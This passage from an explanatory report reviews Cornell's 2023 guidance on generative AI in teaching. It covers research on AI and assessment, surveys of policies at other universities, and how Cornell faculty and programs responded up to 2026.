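Ansari cites a natural experiment in one compulsory undergraduate course, with 1,066 students over five years. The course replaced a take-home exam that allowed AI with a supervised one, keeping the content, grading and examiner the same. The failure rate was between 2 and 6 percent from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 18.4 percent in 2025. The take-home failure rate was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the change of format probably explains part of the rise, even if AI had also been helping weaker students pass.

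Better evidence comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with an interactive graph. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems, by 26.9 percent over eleven quarters. It found a similar but smaller decline in unproctored placement tests and none in proctored ones. If students had just become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

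The researchers then looked at proctored questions that tested whether students had retained what they had learned. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, so if 60 percent of students would have answered correctly before, about 53 percent would now. The same calculation for unproctored tests showed a large *increase* in correct answers, a difference that should worry instructors who rely on homework grades.

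The researchers did not observe whether any particular student used AI, their retention result comes from only 6,698 answers and has a wide margin of error, and their data on study time and retention come from separate sources. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS. Still, the contrast between supervised and unsupervised work is hard to explain without AI, and it supports the Cornell committee's advice to move some assessment into controlled conditions.

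How much assessment to move into the classroom is a harder question. A Cornell professor named Ratcliff, whose policy required students to cite any AI use, told The Cornell Daily Sun in 2025 that large lecture classes would probably have fewer papers and more in-class exams. But students lose time to think when they write in class. Oswaldo Grajeda, a Cornell student whose professor had replaced take-home essays with in-class work in 2023, wanted to write in the dorm for that reason. Chirikov argues in Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* that a research paper or an app takes sustained work, and that a return to traditional exams would narrow what universities teach as well as what they measure.

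The committee's concern for students with disabilities and English learners has held up. Oral exams avoid the false flags that have harmed non-native speakers, but they can put the same students at a disadvantage for how they speak. Ansari's review offers a partial solution, requiring equally strong evidence from every student but allowing different formats. A student who can't fairly show an ability in an oral exam might instead write about a new scenario under supervision. Both formats take staff time, and large courses have the least to spare.

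### Assignments tied to the course

The advice to make assignments more specific to the course has held up least well. It seemed a sensible way to exploit chatbots' limits in 2023, when Peter Katzenstein, a Cornell government professor, said they lacked current information and could not write from experience. Today a student can give a chatbot the lecture slides, the readings and a few personal details.

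Ansari explains the problem by distinguishing friction from assurance. Friction, such as requiring local data or a reference to last week's seminar, makes AI less convenient or its answers worse, but it weakens as the models improve. Assurance gives the instructor direct evidence of what the student can do, through supervised work or in-person questions about the essay. Ansari also cites a small experiment at two British universities in which markers could not reliably recognize work with AI input, and more realistic tasks did not help.

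Assignments on course material may still be better for learning, but they don't show who did the work. Ansari's example is a 500-word description of the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which any chatbot can write. Asking students to apply the theory to a case from the course makes cheating take more effort. A short conversation afterward, in which the student defends specific choices in the essay, gives more assurance that the student wrote it. Ansari concludes that redesigning assignments works only when combined with a check like this, though hardly anyone has tested whether these combinations make grades more valid.

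At one British business school, 74 percent of students did not complete a compulsory declaration of AI use on their coursework, and in a Brazilian survey of 94 law students, 71 percent said they did not indicate when they had used AI. The British figure doesn't show how many of those students had anything to declare. Instructors can still ask for declarations, which give honest students a way to explain their work, but a blank one doesn't show that the student worked without AI.

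## How was the report received and used, at Cornell and elsewhere?

The Cornell report got some attention outside the university, but there is little evidence that other institutions adopted its advice. At Cornell, many of the rules that professors have described fit one of the three course policies. Only one of those professors mentioned using guidance that resembles the report.

### Coverage and use outside Cornell

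The main coverage was the article in Inside Higher Ed, which presented the three policies as a model for "higher education leaders looking to establish policies" and for professors unsure how to handle AI in class. It summarizes the policies without criticism and includes no comment from anyone at another university. An editor evidently thought the advice worth passing on, but the article doesn't show what readers did with it.

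The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organizations, lists the report under the title "GenAI in Education: Usage Guidance". Its one-paragraph notice doesn't mention the three policies or name any institution that uses them. The notice refers to "our effort", so someone connected with the report may have written it, in which case it is closer to publicity than to an outside endorsement.

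Two universities are known to have used the report itself. Brown's AI committee cited it in 2026 when comparing policies elsewhere. Concordia University Chicago's *Policy for Faculty Use of Artificial Intelligence for Course Design and Teaching* (2025) links to a copy of the report as a resource on using AI responsibly in academic work.

That link is in a passage about instructors' own use of AI. For AI in classes, the policy refers instructors to Concordia's library guide and a guide from DePaul University. It lets instructors decide whether and how students may use AI, and encourages them to say so in the syllabus, as Cornell's committee had advised. But it doesn't credit Cornell with the idea or offer three options. Its references include guidelines that ChatGPT produced in January 2024, so some of the policy's advice may have come from ChatGPT.

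Other documents cite Cornell without citing the report. The SUNY guide quotes a sample ban from the website of Cornell's Center for Teaching Innovation, and Concordia takes its definition of generative AI from Cornell's IT pages. *AGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) compiles 80 guidelines on generative AI from six continents, and its entry for Cornell is the IT department's general page on AI. Some of the committee's ideas may have spread through the teaching center's website, but a citation of that website isn't evidence that anyone read the report.

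### Similar policies at other universities

By the end of 2023, many American universities were offering instructors a choice much like Cornell's. Two surveys describe the guidance of that period. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024), McDonald, Johri and colleagues examined public documents from 116 R1 universities, the top Carnegie category for research activity. For *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2023), Wang, Dang and colleagues studied 104 universities at the top of the US News rankings, and later updated their data.

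| | McDonald and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Period covered** | October and November 2023 | Up to April 2024 |
| **Position on AI** | 63% encouraged it, 27% discouraged it, 10% were in between | 55% left the decision to instructors, 10% allowed AI with conditions, 36% were undecided or unclear, none banned it |
| **Sample syllabus wording** | 56% provided it | 62.5% provided it |
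| **AI detectors** | 44% discouraged them, 23% gave guidance on using them | 57% discussed them, none supported using them to determine plagiarism |

Cornell meets the criteria for both samples, so both teams very probably included it, but neither names it in the text of its paper.

In the first survey, 43 universities, or 37 percent, offered instructors three options, such as "embrace", "limit" and "prohibit". Another 21 offered a narrower or broader range. Wang and colleagues found that syllabus templates typically came in restrictive, mixed and encouraging versions, and used Harvard's as their example.

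These similarities are weak evidence that Cornell influenced other universities. Its report came out at most a few months before the first survey, so dozens of universities had little time to copy it. They could easily have arrived at the same scheme on their own, since the obvious choices are a ban, free use and something in between. They may also have borrowed from one another, but neither survey traced where the wording came from.

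The 63 percent figure also needs careful reading, because McDonald and colleagues counted a university as encouraging AI if it gave ample guidance and did not discourage AI use. The guidance could cover classroom use or other matters, such as syllabus wording and ethics. Of the 73 universities in this group, 25 qualified through guidance on those other matters. A university could therefore count as encouraging AI while giving instructors ready-made wording to ban it. Cornell's report would probably have qualified, although its first option was to prohibit AI.

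Cornell's committee seems to have been more specific than most about technical courses. It described particular uses of generative AI in programming and data analysis. McDonald and colleagues found that universities' guidance on classroom activities concentrated on writing. Half of the universities mentioned science and technology courses, often only in passing, and just seven mentioned engineering.

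Of the 57 universities that left the decision to instructors, 27 prohibited AI unless the instructor allowed it, according to Wang and colleagues. The published accounts of Cornell's report don't mention such a default.

McDonald and colleagues criticized the guidance they read. Universities were asking instructors to redesign assignments, teach students to question chatbots and check records of how students had used them, all of which takes time. The researchers found no references to research supporting the recommended methods. They doubted the guidance would increase productivity, and expected more work and perhaps less trust. They based this judgment on the documents and did not measure workload or learning, but professors at Cornell were making a similar complaint.

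### First reactions at Cornell

In autumn 2023, The Cornell Daily Sun interviewed professors and students about AI and Cornell's general response to it. The article doesn't mention the committee's report, but the interviews give an idea of the audience for the committee's advice.

Magnus Fiskesjö, the anthropologist who gave up take-home papers, also worried that chatbots' answers carried preconceived ideas and would "keep us in the box when we ought to be thinking outside of it". Fiskesjö thought AI defeated the purpose of a university, an objection that a rule about attribution would not address.

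Peter Katzenstein, the government professor who designed some assignments around chatbots, thought AI was harder to use in large lectures than in small classes. He encouraged teaching assistants to decide for themselves whether to add AI to their discussion sections. This extends the committee's principle of local choice to teaching assistants, but students in the same course could end up working under different rules.

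Matthew Evangelista, also in government, resented the diversion of resources to AI and wished that the Center for Teaching Innovation could work on "pedagogical advances that the faculty value". Katzenstein disagreed, and thought the diversion was natural because universities adopt technology faster than other institutions do. Evangelista's complaint also applies to the committee's advice, since even an instructor who prohibits AI has to write a policy, explain it and perhaps replace essays with exams.

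The two students in the article were surprisingly sympathetic to restrictions, though their views can't be taken to represent the campus. Oswaldo Grajeda missed writing essays in the dorm but still said students should use AI less or not at all in order to develop. Beatrice Perron-Roy, a first-year student, thought it fair for professors to change writing assignments, since students learn nothing new by having a chatbot write for them.

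Many instructors wanted advice on generative AI. Cornell's Center for Teaching Innovation reported that hundreds had attended its workshops on the subject in the 2023–24 academic year, and that it reached many more through department meetings. The attendance doesn't show how many instructors then chose one of the three policies. The center also devoted its first Teaching Innovation Awards to exemplary responses to AI.

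### The companion reports

Cornell covered AI in research and administration in separate reports. The research report came out in December 2023, and the Administrative AI Task Force, which had more than 30 members from across the university, published *Generative AI in Administration* on January 5, 2024.

The task force was more enthusiastic about using AI to evaluate people than the education committee, which had discouraged its use in student assessment. The Cornell Daily Sun reported that the task force saw significant potential for AI to supplement human review of applications to Cornell, which might give applicants faster answers. Reviewing applications is different from assessing students, but both raise the question of how far to trust software's judgment of a student. The newspaper also cited an article from the University of Southern California's education school, which noted that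 AI might find talented applicants whom admissions processes tend to overlook, but could also reproduce bias in the human decisions used to train it.

The argument about access matters more for teaching. The task force warned that if Cornell didn't provide safe AI tools, people would find their own, possibly unvetted, and put the university's data at risk. Instructors who allow or encourage AI face the same problem, because students who aren't given a safe tool may use whatever service they have, whatever its terms.

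By autumn 2025 Cornell had a web page of AI services and guides for instructors and students. The university supported several tools, including Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and Adobe Firefly, and was still reviewing others, such as Google Gemini and GitHub Copilot, according to The Cornell Daily Sun.

### Course policies in 2025

The best evidence that anyone at Cornell used the report comes from the same October 2025 article. Daniel Susser, who teaches information science, said the administration had recommended that faculty remove AI entirely, incorporate it significantly, or combine the two approaches. He found the guide useful for thinking about how to structure classes.

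The article doesn't name the guide, but the guide's three models closely resemble the committee's, so it was probably the 2023 report or something derived from it. However, "a hybrid of the two" isn't quite the same as allowing AI with attribution. Susser also belongs to the computing college that Bala led at the time of the report, and instructors there may have been more likely to hear of the report.

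After reading the guide, Susser decided to ban AI use "as much as possible." Susser considered it impossible to police, and so planned more in-class exams in place of assignments that students could give to a chatbot. Susser sympathized with students who used chatbots as a shortcut, but thought they would have to learn that practice is the only way to build hard skills.

The other three professors in the article didn't mention any guide. Jan Burzlaff, who teaches Jewish studies, had different policies for two courses on related subjects. In an autumn course on the Holocaust in history and memory, students could not use AI for their writing, because the aim was to practice slow historical interpretation and ethical listening. In the spring course, students would have AI tools analyze survivors' testimonies and then criticize what the software got wrong. Burzlaff opposed a uniform policy, and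 his two courses illustrate why the committee left the choice to instructors.

The policies are less distinct in practice. Hadas Ritz, the engineering professor who lets students use any source for homework, still requires attribution. Students must state whom they worked with and whether ChatGPT solved the whole problem.

Jessica Ratcliff, a historian of science and technology, also required attribution, but did not let AI write the bulk of an essay. Undergraduates who relied on it too heavily would lose marks, and graduate students would face more serious consequences because they were training to be academics. Ratcliff also planned to go back to having history students memorize facts, names and dates, so that they could draw on their own knowledge when AI was unreliable. This carries out the committee's advice to rethink learning outcomes, though that advice emphasized higher-level skills.

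Even Ratcliff, the most openly worried of the four, intended to let students try ChatGPT and Copilot on archival material the following year. Ratcliff and the anthropologist Adam Smith had also founded a group called A-Why? to discuss concerns about AI and suggest policies. Its first roundtable, on AI in humanities research, drew 20 participants. The four professors' policies vary as much as the committee's advice allowed, but four interviews are too few to show how common each policy is at Cornell.

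### Academic integrity and newer AI programs

Cornell also piloted a program called Accepting Responsibility, which let students attend a workshop instead of receiving a recorded violation for a first, small breach of academic integrity, if both the student and the professor agreed. According to The Cornell Daily Sun, Michael Clarkson, a computer scientist, told the Faculty Senate in March 2026 that Cornell's approach was more punitive than that of many of its peers, and that the program kept one incident from permanently affecting a student's future.

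The workshop replaced a full evidentiary hearing, and there had been only two repeat offenders in the pilot, according to The Cornell Review's *Kotlikoff Addresses Faculty Senate* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge that result. Clarkson expected that a resolution to extend the program to the whole university would reach the Senate in April. By September the program was part of the revised Code of Academic Integrity and applied universitywide, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Accepting Responsibility Program Entered Into Revised Code of Academic Integrity* (2026).

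None of these articles connects the program to AI or to the 2023 report. The program could still be useful in AI cases, where a student may have misunderstood one of several course policies and a workshop may do more good than a penalty. But when the evidence is weak, an innocent student accused of using AI might accept the workshop to avoid a hearing, so instructors still need good grounds for an accusation.

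In August 2026 Cornell announced an AI literacy program for all first-year undergraduates. Rob Vanderlan, director of the Center for Teaching Innovation, said students in the pilot had learned about ethical issues they hadn't known of and reflected on their own use of AI, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Launches AI Critical Literacy Program for All First Year Undergraduate Students* (2026). The university's news service also reported "measurable gains in literacy". Both assessments come from Cornell, and knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily lead students to use it less or better.

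The program teaches students about the technology's faults, as the 2023 committee had recommended. However, its stated basis is a newer document, Cornell's Core Principles for Generative AI in Education, written by the Generative AI Education Working Group. An instructor looking for Cornell's current advice should therefore read the principles as well as the 2023 report.

Some instructors are doing much more than setting a syllabus policy. This academic year, 33 are in the AI Experimenters Faculty Fellowship, a Cornell AI Initiative program for people who want to try new classroom tools and rethink their teaching. Their projects include historical chatbots that students can question and challenge, and a robot for a class that otherwise uses few devices, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Cornell professors test AI teaching tools while protecting hands-on learning* (2026).
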